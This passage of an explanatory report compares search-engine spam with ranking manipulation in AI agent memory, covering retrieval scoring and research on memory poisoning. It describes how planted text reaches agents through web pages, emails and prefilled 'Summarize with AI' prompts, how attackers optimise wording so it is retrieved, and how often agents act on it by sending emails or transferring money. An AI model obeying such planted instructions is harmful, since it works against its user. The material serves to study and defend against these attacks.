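# What search-engine spam teaches about ranking manipulation in AI agent memory

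## How search engines rank pages and how AI agents retrieve memories

Web spam is pages or links created to make a page rank higher in a search engine than it deserves. Search companies have fought it for more than two decades. A related problem has appeared in AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model and tools such as a browser, a calendar or an email account to carry out tasks. Many agents have a memory, a store of text that they write to as they work and read from in later sessions. Each item, called a record, may be a fact, a note, a summary or an account of a past task.

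The store soon holds more than the model can usefully read at once. Most designs therefore score the records against the current task and give the model only the few that score highest, much as a search engine shows ten pages out of billions on its first screen. Anyone who can get text into the store can try to push it to the top. A planted record is one that an attacker caused to be stored in memory, and memory poisoning is the use of planted records to change what the agent does later. In most designs, a record that never scores well has no effect, so the attacker must get the planted record to score well in addition to getting it stored.

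### From crawl to results page

Google's guide to its search engine, last updated in August 2025, divides the process into three stages. In crawling, automated programs fetch pages and follow their links to find more. In indexing, the engine analyses each page's content and stores the findings in a large database called the index. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one from each group to represent the rest. Google does not promise to index every page it crawls, and some are left out. In serving, the engine finds pages that match a user's query and orders them using what Google describes as hundreds of factors.

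*Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of research on web spam, sorts ranking factors into two groups. The first measures a page's relevance to the query, which the engine can compute only once the query arrives. The second measures the page's authority, which the engine can compute in advance because it doesn't depend on the query.

The classic measure of relevance is the vector-space model, which turns each page and the query into lists of numbers, with one entry for each word in the whole collection. Each entry is the word's term frequency multiplied by its inverse document frequency. Term frequency is the share of the page's words that this word makes up. Inverse document frequency is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs on every page gets log 1 = 0, so it has no effect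 on the score, while rarer words get more weight. The page's relevance is the cosine of the angle between its list and the query's, a calculation also used in agent memory, as described below. BM25, a popular refinement, follows the same principles. Castillo and Davison point out that this approach is weak because a page's author has complete control over how often each word appears on it.

Links looked harder to fake, since the ones that matter mostly sit on other people's pages. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google as a research prototype with an index of at least 24 million pages, and with it a link score named PageRank. The idea comes from academic citation. A link to a page counts in its favour, a link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page with many outgoing links divides its contribution among them. Gyöngyi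 and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, define the scores by a system of equations, which for a single page *i* comes to

$$p_i = c \sum_{j \to i} \frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

The sum runs over the pages *j* that link to *i*, out(*j*) is the number of links leaving page *j*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The constant *c* is the damping factor, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. (Their own formula has 1 − *c* without the division by *N*. That makes every score *N* times larger and leaves the order of the pages unchanged.)

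Brin and Page explain the score with an imaginary "random surfer". At each step, the surfer either follows a random link from the current page, with probability *c*, or gets bored and jumps to a random page anywhere on the web, with probability 1 − *c*. A page's PageRank is the long-run probability that the surfer is on that page.

In a web of three pages, B and C each link only to A, and A links only to B. Every page gets (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05 from the random jumps. No page links to C, so its score stays at 0.05. Solving the other two equations gives A about 0.486 and B about 0.464. B has only one incoming link, but it comes from the highest-scoring page, so B scores about nine times as high as C. C still passes 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 to A. Because even a page with no incoming links can pass on some score, a spammer can build a link farm, a group of pages made to raise the score of a target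 page.

Brin and Page also mention a variant in which the random jumps land only on one chosen page or group of pages. Under this personalised PageRank, C would score zero unless it was among the chosen pages. They thought the variant could make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible".

PageRank is no longer central to web ranking. Castillo and Davison wrote in 2011 that it probably had little effect on the final order compared with other factors. Google's guide to its ranking systems still lists it as a core system, though in a much changed form. The guide also lists neural matching, which compares the concepts in a query and a page, as well as systems that favour fresh pages for certain queries and a system that leaves out near-duplicates. Another system normally limits each site to two of the top results.

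A search engine shows its ranked results to a person, who usually reads very little of the list. Brin and Page put the limit at the first few tens of results, and the user studies that Castillo and Davison cite found that people scan and click only the top few, which is why a high position is worth money. Still, the person sees titles and addresses, can skip a result that looks wrong, and can go back and try another.

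### The memory cycle

A language model works from its context window, the text that it receives as input, and nothing in that window carries over to another session unless some software saves it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoning attacks on different memory systems, describe the usual cycle in two equations. Before session *t*, a retrieval step ρ takes the user's request *x* and the memory *M* as the previous session left it, and returns some context:

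$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The software puts this context together with the request, and the model goes to work. When the session ends, a write step *U* uses the transcript τ to update the memory:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The transcript includes whatever the agent's tools returned, such as the text of emails and web pages, so text written by strangers can end up in the memory store. Retrieved records go straight into the model's input instead of onto a results page, normally without a person looking at them first.

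*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a record into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing (when a retrieved record shapes the agent's plans and actions), sharing with other agents or users, and forgetting. During storage, systems index, compress and merge records, and let some decay, so a retrieved record may differ from what was originally written. The survey lists retrieval by embeddings, keywords, graphs and combinations of these.

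An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text. A neural network produces it, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists, so a record about cars can match a question about automobiles although the two share no word. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

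The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Lyon. The request has the embedding (4, 3), and the agent's memory holds four records. The first record has the embedding (3, 4), so its cosine similarity to the request is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

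| Record | Embedding | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes window seats on trains | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| The user's sister lives in Lyon | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| The user paid for the last hotel with a company card | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| The user is allergic to peanuts | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

Top-k retrieval returns only the *k* records with the highest scores. With *k* = 2, the model receives the records about the window seat and the sister, but not the one about the company card, which might have mattered for payment. A fifth record with a cosine of 0.85 would take second place and push out the record about the sister. The ranking does not depend on whether the new record is true or who wrote it.

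This is the same cosine that the vector-space model applies to word counts. Memory retrieval uses the central calculation of text search, but on different numbers.

### The scoring rule of *Generative Agents*

Closeness of meaning is rarely a good enough guide by itself, and an early and much copied design added two more signals. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model. Each character has a "memory stream", a list of records in plain language, each with the time of its creation and the time of its last access. Before a character acts, the system scores every record against the current situation:

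$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours, in game time, since the system last retrieved the record. After a day without retrieval the value is 0.89, and after a week it is 0.43. Each retrieval resets the value to 1, which makes another retrieval more likely. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns once, when the record enters the stream. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10, and the model rated "cleaning up the room" a 2. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and that of the current situation.

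The three signals have different units, so the system rescales each to run from 0, for the lowest value among the records, to 1, for the highest. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. They included as many of the top records as fit in the prompt, so *k* has no fixed value.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the four records from the train booking have importance ratings of 3, 5, 2 and 9, and the system last retrieved them 200, 100, 10 and 1 hours ago, respectively.

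| Record | Relevance, scaled | Importance, scaled | Recency, scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window seats | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| Sister in Lyon | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.64 |
| Company card | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.56 |
| Peanut allergy | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The peanut allergy ranks first for a train booking, and the memory that best matches the request ranks last. The ratings and times are made up, but equal weights can produce this result with real data too, because two signals unrelated to the request can together outweigh the one that is related. Rescaling makes the problem worse by stretching even small differences to the full range. If every importance rating in the store were a 4 or a 5, a 5 would still add a full point more than a 4.

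The memory stream also contains "reflections," which are conclusions the model draws from earlier records rather than events a character observed. The model generates them when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It reads the 100 latest records, writes three questions that they could answer, retrieves records for each question, and draws conclusions from what it retrieves. Each reflection is stored in the stream with pointers to the records behind it and is ranked against all other records at the next retrieval.

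### What current systems do

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. Recent simulations do. *GATSim* (2025), a model of urban travel, adds recency and importance to a match by keyword, meaning, or place and time. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the weighted retrieval and the importance score from a language model. Outside simulation, Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems. The signals they describe are meaning, keywords, named entities and links, but not importance ratings or recency decay. The formula is therefore more useful as a list of possible signals than as a description of any given product. The budgets below are the settings Yang and colleagues used.

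Mem0 stores facts as short statements, which a language model extracts from the messages after a session. Anything the model leaves out never enters the store. To retrieve facts, Mem0 combines embeddings, BM25 and named-entity matching, and returns up to 20 results.

A-MEM writes a note for each session, generates labels for it, links it to related notes, and may revise older notes when new material arrives. A search returns five notes in total, including linked neighbours, and these can contain much of the original session text.

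Graphiti, the software behind the memory service Zep, builds a graph whose nodes are entities such as people and places and whose connections are dated facts about how they relate. It also stores the session text as an "episode", but a search returns ten of these facts and no episodes. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, an episode contained the attacker's text word for word, but the returned facts did not include it.

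Letta grew out of MemGPT, a research system from 2023, and has several tiers of memory. A small core memory goes into the model's input every time without a search, so its records don't have to outrank others to be included. Letta searches past conversations and an archive separately, and each search returns five results.

Memora links short facts to the fuller episodes they came from. A search starts with a budget of ten, can follow links or try a reworded query, and returns linked episodes along with the facts. Yang and colleagues show one search that returned 12 facts and 7 episodes. It retrieved the poisoned episode through a link from a harmless fact, not as a direct result.

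Some agents don't rank their memories. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES begins each session by copying its persistent memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A planted record in HERMES therefore reaches the model in every session, while one in OpenClaw reaches it only if a search finds it.

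### Who can write to memory

Outsiders seldom have direct access to an agent's memory, but they seldom need it to get text into it. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which text enters memory, based on what triggers the write and what determines its content.

When an agent reads an *explicit instruction* to remember something, it stores that information. This feature is meant for users, but a language model receives everything as one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish a request typed by its user from a similar sentence on a web page.

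A *system-prompt-driven* write happens when the agent follows a standing policy, typically to save whatever seems relevant or important. Anything the agent reads during a task can trigger a write if the model classifies it as qualifying, so a planted passage only has to look worth keeping and doesn't need to contain a command. Dash and colleagues found that such policies are vaguely worded.

*Compaction* happens when the context window reaches a limit or the session ends. The model condenses the history into a summary for the store, generally without distinguishing the user's statements from text in documents. Long outside texts fill the window sooner, so an attacker can partly control when compaction happens. In HERMES the threshold is only 2,200 characters.

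The last channel, *experience-to-procedure*, turns a finished task into a reusable set of steps, called a skill. The agent may write one after it encounters a new kind of workflow, recovers from an error or is corrected by the user. HERMES has this channel, but OpenClaw does not. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the most serious target because the agent carries them out, whereas facts only inform its reasoning.

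Dash and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and who does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker can only leave text in web pages, documents, emails or tool results that the agent will come across. A web spammer starts from much the same position, publishing a page and waiting for the crawler. However, Google may decline to index a low-quality page, whereas Dash and colleagues write that agents typically store whatever the model decides to store, without any check.

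## What counts as ranking manipulation, and how its effect on memory is measured

Every site owner wants readers to find the site, so a definition of web spam has to separate that wish from abuse. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spam as any deliberate human action meant to give a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. This definition includes failed attempts to raise a page's rank but excludes pages that rank too high by accident.

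A stricter definition at the time counted as spam any change that an author makes solely because search engines exist. Some search engine optimisers, the consultants who help site owners rank higher, used a looser one that counted only attempts to rank for queries unrelated to the page's topic, and called the rest "ethical". Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina rejected the looser definition. They considered a camera shop to be spamming if it used a link exchange to rank higher for cameras, because the exchange does nothing for the shop's visitors. They did not object to optimisers who help authors write clear, well-structured pages.

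They also divide the spammer's techniques into boosting and hiding. Boosting techniques raise the score, for instance by repeating the words of a likely query or building a link farm. Hiding techniques conceal the boosting from visitors and the search company's editors. A spammer may make text the same colour as the background, or redirect visitors to another page as soon as the first one loads. In cloaking, the server gives the crawler one page and human visitors another.

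People rarely look at the records an agent retrieves from memory, so an attacker has little reason to disguise a record once it is stored. Disguise is useful earlier, on the web page or in the email that carries the text to the agent.

Google's policy used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or "manipulate our Search systems into ranking content highly". The policy now says "featuring content prominently" instead, and gives two examples: manipulating rankings and manipulating generative AI responses in Google Search. Schwartz compares the two wordings in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. In *Latest documentation updates*, Google dates the change to 15 May 2026 and calls it a clarification. The new wording fits the way people now use search, since an AI-written answer may not include a ranked list of results.

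Google judges spam largely by its purpose. Its guide to optimising for AI features warns site owners against making a separate page for every way of phrasing a question if they do so "primarily to manipulate rankings" or AI responses. Hidden text is spam if it is there only for the search engine, but not if it is there for screen readers.

In agent memory, ranking manipulation is raising or lowering an item's retrieval score in ways unrelated to its value to the user the agent is working for. The definition includes lowering because an attacker may want to keep a warning from reaching the model. *Generative Agents* rescales each scoring signal to the range of values in the memory store, so a single new record with an extreme value can lower the scores of the others.

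### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put a similar distinction into mathematical form. They study people who adapt to a decision rule, such as job applicants who learn that an employer's software counts open-source contributions. Let *Y* be the quality the employer cares about and *Ŷ* the software's estimate of it. Gaming raises *Ŷ* and leaves *Y* as it was, while improvement raises both. The average improvement that a rule *f* brings about is

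$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people adapt to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ before}]$$

The rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Which one it encourages depends on whether the rewarded behavior causes the desired quality or is only correlated with it. For example, rewarding applicants for open-source contributions improves them if writing open-source code makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely happen to write more of it, applicants can add contributions without gaining any skill.

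In retrieval, *Ŷ* is the score and *Y* is the value to the reader. Miller and colleagues show that even a signal that is only a symptom of quality can encourage improvement, provided that faking the signal alone is harder than raising it by improving quality. Links plausibly worked this way while the easiest way to get them was to publish something worth linking to. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, cheap domains and hosting had made link farms very common by 2005.

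The two accounts give different results for items that a system underrates. Suppose a record says only that the user carries an adrenaline pen, and the agent never retrieves it when booking a restaurant. Rewording the record to mention food allergies raises its score without making it any truer. Under a literal reading of the formula, this is gaming if *Y* is the value of the record's content. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition it is not, because the record deserved the higher score. The definition used here follows theirs and treats the rewording as honest optimisation, because it raises the score by means related to the record's value, connecting it to the tasks where it helps.

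### Falsehood, injection and tampering

Whether a record is true is separate from whether someone has inflated its score. Suppose a web page gets an agent to store the false claim that the user's sister has moved to Marseille. This is memory poisoning but not ranking manipulation, because the claim scores about as well as a true sentence about her address would.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds ranking manipulation to a false memory about the user. A language model proposes rewordings that keep the memory's meaning, and the attack selects the one whose embedding is closest, on average, to questions the user might ask later. The original and the selected rewording make the same false claim, so any gain in score comes from the manipulation.

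Prompt injection is text in outside material that a model mistakes for an instruction. It can do all its damage in one session without changing memory, but memory attacks often use it to get a record saved. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, wrap the false memory in a reusable instruction meant to make the assistant save it. In a later session the original document is gone, and whether the memory comes back depends on the retrieval system.

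Someone who can edit the memory database can change a date or an importance rating directly, which is tampering rather than ranking manipulation. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, draw a similar distinction between direct attacks, which implant entries in the store, and indirect ones, in which the attacker publishes text and waits for an agent to memorise it. A single attack can combine tampering and ranking manipulation. If an intruder implants a record but relies on its wording to get it retrieved, implanting it is tampering and the choice of wording is ranking manipulation. Google treats content that hackers place on other people's sites as spam for much the same reason. The hacker has broken into a site but not into Google's index, so the page still has to rank.

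### Three hard cases

If a user tells an agent five times that they prefer window seats, the store may end up with five similar records. With *k* = 2, two of them could take both places and keep the record about the sister in Lyon out of the model's input. This isn't manipulation, even though repetition is one of the oldest boosting techniques, because the user is the reader and repeating a true preference is decent evidence that it matters. It may still be bad retrieval. If an airline planted the same five records through its web page, that would be manipulation. The operator, who runs the memory system, therefore needs to know where the records came from as well as what they say.

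Outdated records can rank first even when nobody manipulates the ranking. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The memory held the old and new versions, and each question asked for the current one. On 468 facts, cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and BM25 did so 59% of the time. Both versions name the person in the question, so similarity does little to distinguish them. This is a ranking error rather than manipulation because nobody acted to put the old record first. It would become manipulation if someone kept reposting the old fact to keep it on top.

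The third case comes from marketing. *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (Microsoft, 2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Tools for adding such buttons were sold or offered free as a "growth hack". Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and notes that their success varied between assistants and over time.

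The button is clearly a hiding technique, and it poisons memory if the assistant complies. Whether it manipulates retrieval depends on the assistant. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the model's input, so the record doesn't have to compete for retrieval. The company instead manipulates the order in which the assistant recommends products or cites sources. If an assistant searches its memory, a general statement that a company is trustworthy must also score well against the user's later question to be retrieved. Microsoft compares the practice to search-engine poisoning and to adware. Adware is perhaps the closer comparison, since the record stays with the user and keeps promoting the company.

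### Written, retrieved, acted on

A planted record has an effect only if the system stores it, a later search returns it, and the model then does what the attacker wanted. The chance of all three is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Ranking manipulation targets the middle factor, but a low value for any factor is enough to stop the attack.

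Pulipaka and colleagues measured each factor on six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of planted memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools. For related tasks, a separate model that selects memories returned 94% of such memories once they were in the store, and Claude acted on 60% of those it received. Multiplying the three rates gives about 4%, which is low almost entirely because Claude stored so few of the memories. DeepSeek-V4 stored 88.5%, and its rates at the other two stages were 95% and 80%, for a product of about 67%.

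The later task matters as much as the model. Across the six models and both kinds of planted memory, the memory was retrieved 90–98% of the time when the task was related to it and 3–18% when it was not. Once the memory was retrieved, the models acted on it 42–89% of the time for related tasks and 0–17% for unrelated ones. A close match to the task therefore helps an attacker by making the model more likely both to retrieve the memory and to act on it.

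The factors also affect one another. Zang and colleagues ran four existing attacks on four memory systems. Rewriting the planted text to improve retrieval cut the share that survived the writing step from 59.4% to 47.3%, since the additions could obscure the part the attacker needed the system to keep. The writing step also reduced retrieval. Searches returned the planted text 93.1% of the time when the researchers put the original straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time after the memory software had summarised or rewritten it. The researchers' own attack targets whichever stage is currently blocking it, and its overall success rate was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack.

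### What MemoryDojo measured

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks a planted text through all three stages in five memory systems. It has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks that share one memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all tasks come from a single domain, and another 31 mix the four. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed trajectories after loading the memory with a long history of harmless conversations.

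The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first task. The attacker wants the agent to, for example, send a particular email, transfer $10 to a given account or recommend a particular hotel. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. A language model judges whether the text, or a reworded version or fragment of it, is in memory and whether each later search returns it.

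Yang and colleagues used a plain text and one that another model had optimised for each memory system. The table gives their results, in per cent, for single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6-Luna. Results for the plain text are before the arrow, and those for the optimised text are after it. "Written" is a share of runs. "Retrieved" and "acted on" are shares of all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never stored the text. "Runs affected" counts runs in which the agent acted on the text at least once.

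| System | Written | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 23.4 → 47.1 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 23.2 → 30.4 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 23.6 → 64.1 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 13.9 → 29.3 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
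| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 23.7 → 32.1 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

Graphiti and Mem0 end up with nearly the same rate for the plain text, just under 8% of later tasks, by different routes. Graphiti almost always stores the text but usually fails to return it. Mem0 often doesn't store it at all. Dividing its retrieval rate by its writing rate suggests that, once Mem0 has stored the text, searches return it about 93% of the time. (The division is rough, because one rate counts tasks and the other counts runs.)

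In A-MEM, searches returned the plain text in 89.8% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 21.0%. The first figure is high partly because the memory in the test starts empty and gains one note per session, so early searches, which can return five notes, return everything stored. The trajectory lengths that Yang and colleagues list imply that this happened in 413 of the 709 later tasks (58%), so in those tasks the planted note could reach the model without outranking any other note.

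The second figure is low because the agent acted on the text in fewer than one in four of the tasks where it appeared. Some tasks give the agent no natural occasion to make an unrequested bank transfer, and the judge also counts fragments of the text, which may lack the instruction. Zang and colleagues add that a model may reject a memory as irrelevant or inconsistent, or give more weight to other evidence. The rates in *Hidden in Memory* are much higher for related tasks, probably because its planted memories look like user preferences and the researchers wrote half the test tasks on the same topic as the memories.

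MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories give a similar result. The agent acted on the text 27% of the time when A-MEM returned it during a task from the targeted domain, compared with 5% when A-MEM returned it in other domains.

### What optimised text and a longer history changed

A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, optimised the text. It received a description of the memory system and revised the wording over several rounds, using feedback from trial runs in a separate simulated environment. The goal was to make the agent act on the text in as many later tasks as possible, not to raise the text's rank.

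The gains from optimising the text came mostly after retrieval. In A-MEM, the rates of writing and retrieval hardly changed, while the rate of action after retrieval doubled. In Letta, it rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. Graphiti returned the optimised text slightly less often than the plain text, and Mem0's higher retrieval rate seems to come from storing the text in more runs. More copies of the text in new records may also have made it look like an established rule.

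The optimised text was often less effective when agents first read it. With Graphiti, agents acted on the plain text in 23.1% of runs during the task where they first read it, compared with 4.3% for the optimised text. The optimised text had more effect later, so an operator who checked only the first task would have wrongly thought it much less dangerous than the plain text.

The runs with a long history test ranking better because the planted text must compete with many other messages. Before the first task, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with an average of 48 conversations, about 500 messages in all. The next table compares the mixed-domain trajectories without this history (before the arrow) and with it (after), again in per cent.

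| System | Written | Retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 96.8 → 97.6 | 70.0 → 38.0 | 11.8 → 12.3 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 46.8 → 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 96.8 → 100 | 13.2 → 5.3 | 20.8 → 29.0 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25.0 → 12.9 |
| Letta | 96.8 → 96.0 | 55.7 → 7.9 | 25.7 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 0.0 | 37.9 → 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 49.2 → 47.6 | 38.0 → 19.4 | 16.9 → 13.3 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32.3 → 21.8 |
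| Memora | 97.6 → 96.8 | 74.4 → 44.2 | 11.3 → 12.0 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60.5 → 45.2 |

Writing to memory barely changed, and action after retrieval changed fairly little except in Letta. Retrieval fell by between 41% and 86% relative to its earlier value, with the largest drop in Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory. When the text was left out of core memory, it had to compete with other memories in ordinary searches and was rarely retrieved.

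The attack still worked elsewhere. In Memora, the agent acted on the text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but with about 21 such tasks per run, that averages roughly one compromised task per run. The compromised tasks were clustered in certain runs, and 45.2% of runs had at least one.

### Why a high rank is necessary but not sufficient

The long histories show how much less effective an attack becomes when its record falls outside the top *k*, unless the system can give the agent that record some other way, such as through Letta's core memory or Memora's links.

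Whether an agent acts on planted material that reaches the top *k* depends on the model. With the same optimised text, Letta supplied the planted material in every later task when the model was GLM-5.3-Flash, but the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta supplied the material in 72% of tasks, and the agent acted on it in 46%.

The model's answer also depends on what else the search returns. Murshed compared two memory policies that put the same sentence first for all 468 questions and differed only in the records below it. When the records showed no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. Outdated versions of the fact, lower in the list, were enough to mislead the models. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) studies the same failure with invented facts. A memory may contain a statement that Pierre Beaumarchais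 wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later correction that names Thomas Kyd instead. A model that receives the correction can still answer Beaumarchais.

A planted record may therefore do harm from fifth place, and one in first place may fail because a true record is retrieved alongside it. Measures based only on the top result miss both cases. In 42 comparisons between memory policies, Murshed found that choosing by the share of correct first results led to the wrong policy 13 times, judged by the accuracy of the final answers. Choosing by how often the top five results held both a current and an outdated version led to the wrong policy only twice.

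## Relevance: from keyword stuffing to text written to match future queries

Outsiders can influence relevance more directly than any other ranking signal, because it depends on the text they supply. It was also the first signal that web spammers attacked. Stanford NLP's *Spam*, part of a 2008 textbook, gives the example of a search for "maui golf real estate". Someone who types this probably wants to buy property, so sellers had good reason to want the top position. On a search engine that scored pages by term frequency, they could get it by repeating those four words many times, which is called keyword stuffing.

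### Stuffing for one query, dumping for many

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina illustrate the scoring with a page of 30 words, 6 of which are "apple", so the term frequency is 6/30 = 0.2. The word appears on 4 of 40 pages, and they leave out the logarithm, so the inverse document frequency is 40/4 = 10 and the page scores 2 for the query "apple". Adding ten more copies of the word raises the term frequency to 16/40 = 0.4 and doubles the score, although the page contains no new information about apples.

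A spammer can't do much to change inverse document frequency on the web, because the web is too large, but a memory store may be small enough for planted records to change it. If 2 of 200 records mention Lyon, the word has a weight of log(200/2), or about 4.6. Adding ten planted records that mention Lyon would cut this to log(210/12), or about 2.9, for legitimate records too. This matters in systems that match keywords, as Mem0 does with BM25.

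Term frequencies on a page add up to 1, so no page can have a high frequency for hundreds of different words. Spammers could repeat a few words to score highly for a few queries, or dump in many unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, to match many queries weakly. Dumping worked best for rare words, because few other pages contained them.

Doorway pages avoid this trade-off. Each one contains text chosen to rank for particular keywords and sends visitors to another page, usually a commercial one. Pages are easy to make, so a spammer could make a separate one for each query. Google still bans pages made to rank for "specific, similar search queries", such as sets of pages aimed at different cities that all lead to the same page.

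When search engines began to screen out heavy keyword repetition, spammers found ways to disguise it. In one technique, called weaving, they copied a news article and inserted the target words at random points, so that the repeated words made up a smaller share of the text.

### The same objective with embeddings

Repeating a word has no simple effect on an embedding, but an attacker can still search for text that scores well. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, look for the text *a* with the highest average similarity to a set *Q* of expected queries:

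$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E(q) \cdot E(a)$$

Here *E* turns a text into its embedding. The sum can be rearranged into the dot product of *E*(*a*) and the average query embedding, so the attacker is aiming at one point, the centre of the expected queries. If every embedding has length 1, the best possible average cosine equals the length of the average query embedding.

Suppose two requests about trains have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99, so one record could match both almost perfectly. Two unrelated requests at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of length 0.71, so no record can have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with both. An attacker therefore faces much the same choice as a web spammer, who can match a few similar queries closely or many different ones more loosely.

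Zhong and colleagues began with an ordinary passage and replaced its tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time, using the embedding model's gradients to find replacements that would raise the score. To cover varied queries, they grouped similar ones and made a passage for each group, rather like a set of doorway pages. They added 50 such passages to a collection of 2.7 million from Wikipedia. With the embedding model Contriever, at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 for 99.4% of test questions that the attack had not used. The same passages worked on 94.1% of questions in a separate collection about finance. The attack was less effective on other models. With DPR, for example, the rate on the Wikipedia questions was 18.8%.

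Zhong and colleagues' attack needed access to the embedding model's internals and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, a complete training set of queries. The passages it produced were unreadable strings of unrelated words, and those made for one model almost never worked on another.

Much of the success came from the scoring rule. The systems used the inner product, which favours long vectors, and the planted passages had unusually long ones. Capping vector length at 1.75 cut the success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the accuracy of normal retrieval fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The success rate was zero with cosine similarity, which ignores length. A memory system that uses cosine would have resisted these passages, though later attacks target cosine directly.

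Zhong and colleagues also tried the same objective on BM25. The search arrived at keyword stuffing, producing passages such as the word "what" repeated fifty times. None of them succeeded against BM25 on any query, probably because a word shared by many different questions is also common in the collection, so BM25 gives it little weight.

### When the attacker knows the question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on this design. In the paper's stricter setting, the attacker can't read the collection or query the retriever or the language model, but knows the exact question in advance and can add five texts to the collection to target it.

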